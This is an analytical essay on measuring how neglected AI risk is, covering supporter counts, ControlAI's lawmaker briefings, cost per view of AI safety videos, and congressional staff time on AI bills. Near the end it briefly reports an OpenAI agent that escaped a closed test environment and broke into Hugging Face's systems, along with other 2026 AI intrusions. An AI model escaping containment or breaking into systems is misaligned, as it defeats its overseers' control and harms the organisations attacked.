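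Using the lowest score is also a problem when talent is scarce, because that score reflects whichever resource is most plentiful. In a field with ample money and few experienced people, another dollar may achieve little while another experienced person achieves a great deal, so a donor and a job-seeker can't both rely on a single score.

Even so, a resource can make a problem less neglected without being transferable. A malaria researcher who would never work on anything else still takes up opportunities in malaria research. Supporters who could never have been persuaded to take up another cause likewise make AI risk less neglected if they have done work that the next dollar would have paid for. Their work shouldn't be left out of the total just because they are hard to reassign, though that difficulty is a good reason to distrust the exchange rate.

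### From a poll answer to a year of volunteering

The third column is hardest to defend where it gives the same value to people who do very different amounts. McCarthy and Zald separate a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from an organisation's constituents, who provide it with resources. They avoid the word "member" because it can mean anything from slight to intense involvement, and they distinguish full-time staff from "workers" who give time occasionally. By these definitions, the 73% of Americans who worry about human survival are adherents at most, and many may not even be adherents, since a person can fear AI without supporting a ban on superintelligence or any other campaign's demand.

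McCarthy and Zald see turning adherents into constituents as one of the main tasks of a movement's organisations. They are willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement with grass-roots support, provided that the movement is well organised and can draw on the power and resources of an established elite. If they are right, movements seldom lack public concern, and that concern becomes an input only when it leads somebody to give time or money. This is a reason to read EBSCO's list of resources narrowly and to leave opinion poll answers out of the supporter column.

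Constituents also differ in what they can contribute. Freeman distinguishes time and commitment, which any participant can give, from specialised resources such as expertise and access to decision-makers. Few participants have specialised resources, and a movement needs only a few who do, because the returns diminish very quickly. A retired minister who telephones former colleagues and a student who joins a march each count as one supporter in the table, but a second retired minister may add less than a second student.

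One remedy is to count hours instead of people, which removes most of the dispute over who qualifies as a supporter. At the table's implied rate of $50 an hour, answering a pollster is worth nothing to the cause, a ten-minute email is worth about $8, and volunteering three hours a week for 50 weeks a year is worth $7,500. Counting hours still doesn't capture what is special about the minister's telephone calls.

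At $50 an hour, matching the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would take 36 million hours of volunteering. That equals 240,000 people volunteering one evening a week for a year, or about 216 million ten-minute emails. ControlAI reports that it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to US elected officials. At ten minutes each, these come to about 32,500 hours, worth about $1.6 million, or roughly a thousandth of the expected grants.

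## Is attention something money buys, and so already counted?

ControlAI's supporters sent those 195,000 messages through an online tool that the campaign built and promotes. The campaign pays its staff and buys its advertisements with money that a careful total already includes. If attention is an output of money and work, adding the messages to that total is like adding the value of mosquito nets to the budget of the charity that bought them.

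### Counting the same effort twice

If funders spend $100 million a year on a problem, including $10 million on videos and lobbying, an assessor who values the resulting attention at cost and adds it to their spending counts that $10 million twice and gets $110 million. If b is the share of spending that goes on winning attention, the total is 1 + b times the correct figure. Since b can't be more than 1, this mistake can at most double the total, which would lower the problem's score on the 80,000 Hours scale by about 0.6 points.

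The error can be much larger if the assessor doesn't value attention at cost. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million to recruit 200,000 subscribers. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100 a supporter, the subscribers add $20 million to the total, on top of the $1 million. But the hours that subscribers give for free do belong in the total, as unpaid labour, because no budget includes them.

All this assumes that spending produces attention. Two attempts to measure what money buys, one for online videos and one for briefings of lawmakers, give some idea of how far that is true.

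### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much viewing AI safety channels produce per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or money. Most values lie between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might rate a billion.
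- Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well a minute of the video conveys something important. An average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, scores 1.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with what the assessor wants viewers to hear, from −1 to 1. Two donors who disagree about pausing AI could therefore give the same video different scores.

Costs include creators' unpaid time, valued at what they could earn elsewhere. Abramovitch and Chen then subtract any income from advertisements and sponsors.

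For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch multiplied the views of each video by its length, assumed that viewers watched a third of it, and got 31.6 million minutes. The estimated cost was $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. Abramovitch set the audience quality at 12 because everyone in an informal survey of about 50 people had named Miles first, and three people credited the videos with bringing them into the field. With the other two factors at 1, the total is 379 million quality-adjusted minutes, or about 380 per dollar.

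Miles replied with corrections. The channel's own data showed 46.4 million minutes, and appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million. Miles had also received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen answered that the $1 million included the value of Miles's own time.

| Viewing counted | Cost | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | about 380 |
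| Channel's own data, 46.4 million | $1 million | about 560 |
| The same plus Computerphile, 143.7 million | $1 million | about 1,700 |
| The same plus Computerphile, 143.7 million | $300,000 | about 5,700 |

The highest figure is fifteen times the lowest, even with the audience factor fixed at 12. Miles also pointed out that some early videos, which account for about 22 million of the minutes, were made without funding. A list of grants would not include the work that went into those videos.

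The original estimates put good channels at roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compare this with simpler ways of buying viewing time. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. Part of the gap comes from the quality adjustment, which gave every channel's audience a factor of at least 2. But money does buy viewing, and good creators seem to get more of it per dollar than advertisers do.

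The ranking of channels depends heavily on the unit. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the study, recalculated the results as views per dollar.

| Channel | Estimated cost before income | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
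| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

The short TikTok clips came first by a wide margin on views but did badly on minutes watched, with only 18 per dollar before any quality adjustment. Trazzi then supplied the actual viewing time, which raised the figure to 160. Dickens argued that a viewer's first minute probably matters far more than the hundredth, so counting minutes favours long videos. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less, and that a ten-minute video, a podcast or a book is more likely to get them to act.

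A donor also can't tell from these figures what the next dollar would buy, because they are averages over everything a channel has made. AI in Context had made only one major video, and a member of its team warned that the next would probably do less well.

### Minutes watched or emails sent

Abramovitch's reply treats action as the real aim. Trazzi (2025) argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewer-minutes are then the wrong proxy. In May 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations released a video made to get viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations led to far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

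Trazzi therefore proposes multiplying views by the three quality factors and then by the number of successful calls to action per view. Trazzi acknowledges that a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years, which a count of this month's emails would miss. Trazzi also has an interest in the outcome, having made two of the channels that Abramovitch and Chen scored, though the example that supports the proposal is someone else's work.

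Emails are only a means of winning over parliamentarians, and at the rate ControlAI's British subscribers achieved, the Siliconversations video would have won over one or two.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

ControlAI also approaches lawmakers directly. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how this began. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, emailed British parliamentarians without an introduction, kept following up, and offered a 45-minute briefing. The campaign then asked them to sign a public statement that cites experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About one in three signed.

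The success rate later rose to about one in two. By 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among lawmakers who weren't already supporters when they met the campaign, 48.5% signed. If that rate applies to 160 meetings, the briefings produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came from people who signed by email or before their meeting. In late July, Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125 supporters, so recruitment may have slowed.

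Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, reports that by March the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed.

Britain's House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour count 21 public declarations in which British lawmakers briefed by the campaign addressed extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. In March, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, NC12, which would let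 a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By May the House of Commons had not considered it.

These are modest policy results. The Lords debates several subjects on a typical sitting day, and its debates don't oblige the government to do anything. Backbench MPs propose many amendments that never become law. But these results are more than a poll answer or a viewing figure, because they put politicians on record and used parliamentary time.

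The evaluation gives staff numbers instead of costs. About three people worked on the British briefings for 16 months, or four years of work in total. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per staff member per year, that is $400,000, or $3,200 a signature. Counting the campaign's entire staff of 9 to 15 people would raise this to between $10,000 and $16,000, but some of them worked on other countries or on advertising. Each signature won by subscribers took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, which would cost about $8,000 to $17,000 at ten minutes an email and $50 an hour. So briefings probably took fewer hours per signature, although the campaign has to pay its advisers, while its subscribers write for free.

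### Did the briefings cause the support?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership and had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press, recruited 87 in a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, averaged about 45. The campaigns asked for different things, and some signatures carry more political risk than others, so the comparison is better evidence that ControlAI was fast than of its exact rank.

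The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. They disclose this and concede that some parliamentarians might have reached similar views anyway, since the press was covering AI risk widely. They still call ControlAI the major contributor to lawmakers speaking out, because Britain was the only country where so many had done so.

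That inference is sound for the signatures, since there would have been nothing to sign if no one had written a statement and asked for names. It is weaker for the signers' beliefs, because lawmakers in a country without such a campaign might be just as worried.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, also describes how recruiting became easier. The first supporters were the hardest to win, and numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each further signature took less effort. García Martínez credits two outside developments as well: sexualised deepfakes had made the harms of AI hard to ignore, and the pace of progress had made the subject feel immediate. ControlAI paid for neither, so its spending can't fully explain the support it won.

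### Where the measurements stop

Measuring what money achieves means following a chain:

spending → views or meetings → changed belief → action → policy

The first step, buying views, has a market price. Miotti and colleagues estimate that a thousand YouTube ad views cost between $3 and $23, so $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. Each later step is harder to measure, and most available figures cover only the early steps.

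Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes directly measure only viewing. The quality factors stand in for the later steps, but they are the assessor's guesses about what viewers will do. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, surveyed readers to see whether their beliefs changed. Its founder reported in a comment on the YouTube study that an average of 22% of people persistently changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its material. Such a survey doesn't show whether anyone acted on their new beliefs.

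| Measure | Last step it observes |
|---|---|
| Advertisement views | Views |
| Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes | Views |
| Existential Risk Observatory's surveys | Belief |
| Emails per view | Action by the public |
| Signatures and declarations | Action by lawmakers |
| The NC12 amendment | A proposed policy |

A measure further along the chain isn't always more complete. A signature is an action, but a lawmaker might sign to please a colleague without believing that AI could cause extinction. ControlAI asks for public support partly because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time.

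Who changes their mind also matters. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people will decide how much political will there is. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027*, an essay about how superintelligence might arrive. If an assessor gave Vance an audience quality of 10 million, a hundredth of the suggested maximum for a president, one hour of reading would count as 600 million quality-adjusted minutes. That exceeds the original estimate for Miles's entire channel, but it depends almost wholly on the made-up figure for audience quality.

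There are only forecasts for the final step, from action to policy. Miotti and colleagues think that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million would give it about 30%. In a discussion of the plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one of them said that two authors had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. A critic replied that politicians can be reassuring in conversation without acting on what they say, or can reassure the opposing side as well.

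Whether attention is double counted doesn't depend on how well the later steps go, since the money is in the total either way. The missing measurements matter more to a donor who wants to know whether the spending achieved anything.

### Attention that appears in no budget

The output view fits ControlAI's signatures fairly well, but it can't explain most of the attention AI has received since 2022. The sixfold jump in news coverage followed the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI spent money on that product, but that spending isn't part of any budget for reducing AI risk. And no campaign paid for the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems.

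Public concern also seems too widespread for campaigns to have bought most of it. Miotti and colleagues put ControlAI's current reach in the United States at about 200 million views, paid and unpaid, or less than one per adult. They expect people to remember a message only after at least seven viewings. By that rule, 200 million views could get at most 29 million people to remember one message, far fewer than the 190 million or so who tell pollsters they are concerned. Other groups campaign too, and a single news story can worry someone, but the difference is large.

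The press figures are similarly lopsided. ControlAI credits its outreach to journalists with 22 publications about superintelligence. That may be a noticeable share of the coverage of extinction risk from AI, but a few news sites can publish hundreds of articles on AI in a month.

Campaigns also use attention they didn't buy. García Martínez took recent newspaper articles to early meetings as evidence that the public cared, and parliamentarians often asked to keep them. ControlAI had commissioned some of the polls it showed parliamentarians but also cited others. The opening argument of each briefing relied on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. A signature that seems to result from three advisers' work therefore also depends partly on the work of reporters, pollsters and another charity.

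### Leaving out what the budget already covers

Assessors should therefore leave bought attention out of the total, because the money spent on it is already counted, and record unbought attention separately. They should record it in units such as articles or hearings, because giving it a dollar value would require first deciding whether the attention had used up opportunities or created them.

The rule works for simple cases. ControlAI's briefings stay out, and the surge of articles after ChatGPT goes into the separate record. But the rule leaves a gap when somebody paid for the attention and the total doesn't include the payment. Cognitive Revolution, for example, earned about $500,000 from sponsors and viewers, which covered two-thirds of its estimated costs. If the total includes only grants from AI safety funders, it leaves out that part of the channel's work.

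Spending by AI companies raises the same problem. The evaluation of ControlAI counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Companies bought that attention to promote their own interests. Leaving it out would be misleading because no safety budget covers it, and so would recording it as attention that nobody paid for.

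Past spending is also a problem, because the 80,000 Hours table counts a single year's spending and attention can outlast the year in which someone paid for it. The Center for AI Safety's statement took money and work to produce in 2023 and was still helping ControlAI in 2026. Miotti and colleagues say that a statement like this brings only a temporary burst of coverage unless a campaign keeps using it. The 2026 budget includes the advisers who used the statement but not the work of collecting the signatures.

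A better version of the rule leaves out attention if the total already includes the money or labour that produced it. Any other attention goes into the separate record, with a note of who or what produced it. Sponsored podcasts, industry lobbying, old campaigns and accidents can all go in that record without being treated as the same thing.

The hardest case is a campaign that amplifies an event. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws in major operating systems, Miotti used the announcement in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* to argue that the danger was near. ControlAI's budget covers writing the article but not the news that gave readers a reason to open it.

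Suppose such an event alone would lead to 100 articles, a campaign alone to 10, and the two together to 150. If the assessor counts the event first, the campaign gets credit for the other 50 articles. If the assessor counts the campaign first, it gets credit for only 10 and the event for 140. Both calculations are correct, because 40 of the articles needed both the event and the campaign.

For a campaign that responds to news, it makes sense to start with the event, since it had already happened when the campaign decided what to do. The assessor would record 100 articles as unbought and leave out the other 50, whose cost is in the campaign's budget. But the budget is the same whether the campaign produces 10 articles or 50, so the total doesn't show that the event let the campaign produce five times as many articles for the same money. The figure of 100 is also a guess, because nobody sees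 the coverage that would have appeared without the campaign. Newspapers that would have ignored the campaign in a quiet month may call it for a comment after an accident, and even their editors might struggle to say whether the accident or the campaign produced the story.

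## How scarce are legislators' hours and staff time?

Of the four kinds of attention, legislators' time looks the most like money, because it is limited, people can count it, and somebody decides how to use it. Each of these is only partly true in the US Congress, which publishes more figures than most legislatures.

### Agenda space

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) observe in *The Politics of Attention* that politicians rarely lack information. Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and academics send Congress far more than anyone there can read. The hard part is choosing which problems to work on, and every choice uses up agenda space, which is a legislature's limited time for hearings, debate and committee work.

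Congress copes by dividing the work. Small communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time. Each includes a few committees, the agencies that run the policy and the interest groups that care about it. Dozens of these communities can work at once. When an issue needs a decision by the whole chamber, members have to take it up and leave others waiting, a step the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen calls the "serial shift" (Policy & Politics, 2026).

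Jones and Baumgartner conclude that policy stays the same for years while errors build up, then changes abruptly once an issue reaches the main agenda. They also conclude that how strong a warning must be to get an issue onto that agenda depends on what else is happening. A warning about AI risk that would lead to action in a quiet month may therefore lead to none in a crowded one.

Agenda space is also less rigid than it looks from the calendar. Lewallen (2024) points out in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* that policymakers schedule some issues to come up regularly, which guarantees them attention at some point. The annual defence and spending bills are examples, and sponsors of AI measures have used them heavily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members had introduced hundreds of bills containing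 the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions inside defence or spending acts. A sponsor who adds a provision to a bill Congress has to pass anyway doesn't need separate floor time.

### What Congress has to spend

Each chamber of Congress meets on roughly 150 to 180 days in a typical year. Party leaders decide what reaches the floor and committee chairs decide most of what gets a hearing, so no single person allocates all of the time. According to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, AI falls within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen committees, at least eight of which held hearings on it within six months.

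Congress heard from 102 witnesses at AI hearings in 2025. Nobody seems to publish a running total of the hearings themselves, but if a typical one has four witnesses and lasts two hours, Congress held about 25 that year and spent about 50 hours on them. That is roughly one hearing for each committee that could claim jurisdiction over AI. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%.

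Staff are more plentiful. Neither chamber publishes an official staff total, so the figures below are counts of names in the chambers' telephone directories, taken from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

| Staff | House, 2023 | Senate, 2022 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' offices in Washington | 3,707 | 2,507 | 6,214 |
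| Members' offices in districts and states | 2,973 | 1,655 | 4,628 |
| Committees | 1,170 | 1,194 | 2,364 |

Congress generally treats committee staff as its subject experts, as Saksa explains in the newspaper Roll Call. Between 1977 and 2023, their number fell by 38% in the House but rose by 10% in the Senate. Petersen suggests that work may have moved from joint activities, such as drafting and oversight, to the services that individual members provide to constituents. The average House office has 15 employees, about half of whom work in the district, and has to cover every subject from veterans' pensions to AI.

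### Bills in Congress and in the states

Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills introduced in the current Congress by February 2026, one of which had passed. Legis1 sells legislative data and doesn't explain its method, so the total is only a rough guide. In June, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent.

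State legislatures look far busier than Congress. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, up from 634 introduced and 99 enacted the year before. About 12% of the state bills became law, compared with fewer than 1% in Congress.

The gap is smaller when individual legislatures are compared. The states' 144 laws in 2025, a record year, average about three per state. Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws between 2016 and 2025, or 2.5 a year, which is nearly the same rate, though Congress fell well below that average in 2025. The states produce more mainly because there are fifty of them, each with its own calendar, so together they have far more agenda space than Congress.

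### Why the trackers disagree

A reader who looks up the number of state AI bills in 2025 can find answers from 210 to 1,208.

| Tracker | Introduced | Enacted | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Bills related to AI, all year |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | 1,033 | not given | Bills that mention AI, even in passing |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | AI-related bills to late October |
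| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | about 20 | Bills likely to affect private companies |
| Stanford HAI | not given | 150 | Laws whose final text has the words "artificial intelligence" |
| NYU Center on Technology Policy | not given | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data-centre laws listed separately |

The second row comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), the third from a Transparency Coalition press release (2025), and the last from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

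Most of the difference comes from what each tracker leaves out. The National Conference of State Legislatures includes commemorative and commendatory resolutions that mention AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), which contains the Future of Privacy Forum's list, leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, as well as those on criminal law, elections, housing and public education. Leaving out criminal law removes many of the bills on sexual deepfakes. The meaning of "enacted" also varies. Of the 20 or so laws on the forum's list, nine were still waiting for a governor's decision.

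Counts of federal AI legislation also differ. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* lists more than 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which passed, whereas the Congressional Research Service finds that most recent Congresses passed AI laws. This is probably because the tracker counts only bills about AI, while the Research Service also counts AI provisions inside larger acts.

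Legislative time can be measured only after someone decides what to count. Grant money can be counted in dollars, but a count of bills gives a hundred-page regulatory scheme the same weight as a resolution congratulating a school robotics team.

### How many staff hours does an AI bill get?

Nobody records the hours that congressional staff spend on AI, but a rough estimate is possible:

hours per bill = (staff × share working on policy × hours a year × share of time on AI bills) ÷ AI bills a year

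Members' Washington offices and committees have 8,578 staff in total. The working assumptions are that half of them work on policy, while the rest handle the press, scheduling, visitors and administration, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. Legis1's 145 bills in about 14 months come to roughly 125 a year.

The share of policy staff's time spent on AI bills is the hardest figure to guess. Congress numbers its bills in order, and the highest numbers in Steptoe's June tracker are 9279 for the House and 4407 for the Senate. Together they imply at least 13,600 bills in about 18 months, or some 9,000 a year, so AI bills were about 1.4% of the total. Staff also spend time on hearings, letters and oversight, so the assumption here is that AI bills take 1% of their time.

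The result is about 86,000 hours a year, or 690 hours per bill, a third of one person's working year. The last column of the table shows how this total changes when one assumption varies and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Value used | Plausible range | Hours per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Washington staff working on policy | 50% | 30% to 70% | 410 to 960 |
| Hours worked a year | 2,000 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 620 to 860 |
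| Share of their time on AI bills | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | 140 to 3,400 |
| AI bills introduced a year | 125 | 50 to 300 | 290 to 1,700 |

The share of time matters most, because the estimate varies 25-fold across its range. The number of bills matters second most, with a sixfold range because state trackers differ by about that much and federal ones may too. Better staffing data would hardly improve the estimate. Asking a sample of legislative aides to keep a time diary for a month would help more.

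Even a reliable average would hide wide variation, since some bills get an afternoon's work and others get years of it. Many bills also share text, as House and Senate versions of the same proposal do. The ACLU (2026) and researchers at Brown University analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, and found that drafters often borrow and refine language from other bills. An aide who copies a section from another state's bill may need only a few hours to draft it, but still needs just as long to check whether it makes sense.

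Time is probably scarcer in state legislatures. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 bills for 2023, so the number grew at least sixfold in two years. If the number of staff and the share of their time spent on AI had stayed the same, each bill in 2025 would have had at most a sixth of the hours. That share must have grown somewhat, but it would have had to grow at least sixfold to keep the hours per bill constant. By March 2026 lawmakers had introduced another 800 or more bills, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The foundation is a free-market think tank that dislikes regulation, but its complaint that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of what they propose is plausible.

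### More staff or more days

Donors and governments can increase the staff hours available. Fellowships such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical training in congressional offices, usually for about a year. Ten fellows working full-time on AI bills would add 20,000 hours a year, nearly a quarter of the 86,000 in the estimate. A legislature can also set up an expert office. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it ended the office's funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since built a team that does some of the same work.

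Donors can't buy more floor time in the House. Leaders could lengthen the session, but the sponsors of other bills would want the extra days too. If a legislature has plenty of floor time but few experts, a fellow could turn a bad law into a good one, or help pass a law that otherwise wouldn't exist. But if floor time is the constraint, even an excellent bill written by that fellow may have to wait until the legislature has dealt with the budget.

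There is a good argument that expertise is a bottleneck. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) accept that partisanship has worsened gridlock in Congress, but they trace the broader problem to the capacity of its committees to process information about problems and solutions. Saksa describes a House hearing at which conservative and liberal experts all asked for more staff. The volume of lobbying also supports this argument. Legis1 counts 475 organisations that had filed lobbying reports on AI in the current Congress, more than three for every AI bill. Congressional offices lack somebody who can tell which of these organisations' claims are sound, and a technically trained fellow is well placed to do that.

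There is much less direct evidence that such staff change outcomes. A fair test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, because an office that applies for a technologist probably cares about technology already. Counting the bills that former fellows worked on can't separate the fellows' effect from the effect of the office's existing interest.

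The House's task force on AI suggests that expert work can become legislative text, but slowly, though the task force included members as well as the staff who supported them. House leaders set it up in February 2024 with 24 members from both parties, and by December it had produced a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. PYMNTS reports that many of its proposals went into the American Leadership in AI Act. AIP's *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the House on 27 April 2026. That was 16 months after the report, and introducing a bill is easier than passing one.

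A bill introduced in July 2026 shows more clearly how preparation can help. On 16 July the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its own AI agents had done it after escaping from a closed test environment. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act that day, to set up a framework for testing advanced models before their release. Such a bill takes more than a few hours to write, so Warner's staff had probably drafted most of it before the news broke, which let him introduce it while people were paying attention. This is only one case, and it shows that prepared staff can speed up a bill's introduction, not that they can get it passed.

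### What the time goes on

Most of the time legislators spend on AI goes to subjects other than catastrophic risk. The state figures are the most detailed, although they count bills and laws rather than hours.

| Subject | Share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 46% | State AI laws enacted in 2025 (MultiState) |
| Companion and similar chatbots | 13% | State AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026 (Brennen) |
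| Employment | 9.6% | Industry-related state bills in 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) |
| "AI safety" and frontier models | 8.3% | Industry-related state bills in 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) |
| Safety of frontier models | 1.4% | State AI laws enacted in 2025 (MultiState) |

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and most warnings about catastrophe concern them. The last row consists of two laws, one in California and one in New York, that require the developers of such models to publish or share safety reports. The 8.3% in the row above it is a share of a narrow list and comes to about 17 bills, or about 1.4% of MultiState's 1,208. The two laws can't have taken much of the states' time unless they took far more work than the other 142. They may have, since bills that large companies oppose take longer to negotiate than bills against sexual deepfakes.

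Companion chatbots were the busiest subject of 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them, mostly to protect children and people at risk of self-harm, and enacted 14 by July. Data centres were nearly as busy a subject. States passed 28 laws on them in the same six months, many to keep the cost of new power supplies off household bills. Brennen counts these laws separately from the 109 AI laws.

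Congress has spent a good deal of time on whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Republican senators proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The White House then pursued the same aim through an executive order in December and kept pressing Congress for legislation. This dispute is called preemption, because a federal law would override the states' laws. It hasn't settled what the rules for AI should be, and a count of bills barely reflects the time spent on it.

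Steptoe's June tracker shows some of what members were proposing just before the summer's incidents. Its section on restrictions for AI developers and users has 23 entries. Nine are about China, export controls or other foreign dealings, six are about children and chatbots, and three are about prices set by algorithms. The other five range from sports betting to copyright. None of the 23 descriptions mentions catastrophe or loss of control. Steptoe, a law firm, selects bills its clients need to watch, so other bills may have mentioned these risks without being listed in this section.

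On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power, with company executives and academics. Elsewhere in Congress, members were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and the budget of the Department of Homeland Security. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) names eight members who spoke:

- James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots.
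- William Timmons asked whether to outlaw pornographic images that use a real person's likeness.
- John McGuire feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces take lethal action.
- Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the Iran war, and its energy use and effect on the climate.
- Dave Min feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for what constituents were about to feel.
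- Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before it was too late.
- Eric Burlison praised AI in factories and asked how a district could attract AI companies.
- Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction".

Only Crane's question was plainly about catastrophe, though Min and Frost may have had something like it in mind. If the eight had shared two hours equally, catastrophe would have had 15 minutes, or 45 if Min's and Frost's questions are counted. Several members also brought up Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability Anthropic had just announced. One witness, Robert Atkinson of a technology think tank, told the members that AI wasn't going to kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

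### How much of this belongs in the total?

The congressional aides missing from the count of people who work on catastrophic risk are probably few. The estimate of 86,000 hours for all AI bills equals 43 full-time posts. If between 1.4% and 8.3% of that went on catastrophic risk, as the state figures suggest, Congress had the equivalent of one to four people on the subject before the summer of 2026. Even with 5% of policy staff's time going to AI bills, the top of the range above, the figure would be 3 to 18. The AI safety field already had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, so including these aides would raise the total by less than 2%. (A fellow whose stipend comes from an AI safety funder is in the budget already.)

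Because the number is small, congressional staff time has hardly made AI risk less neglected. For the same reason, a handful of extra people could double the hours Congress gives to the subject, though they would make no visible difference to the field as a whole. These figures leave out members' own time, which is hard to express as a number of posts.

### After the summer of 2026

Within two months of the Hugging Face intrusion, the congressional agenda looked quite different. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the situation on 10 September. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. People close to the talks said the main reason for them was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human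 extinction. Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation. Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and had arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others.

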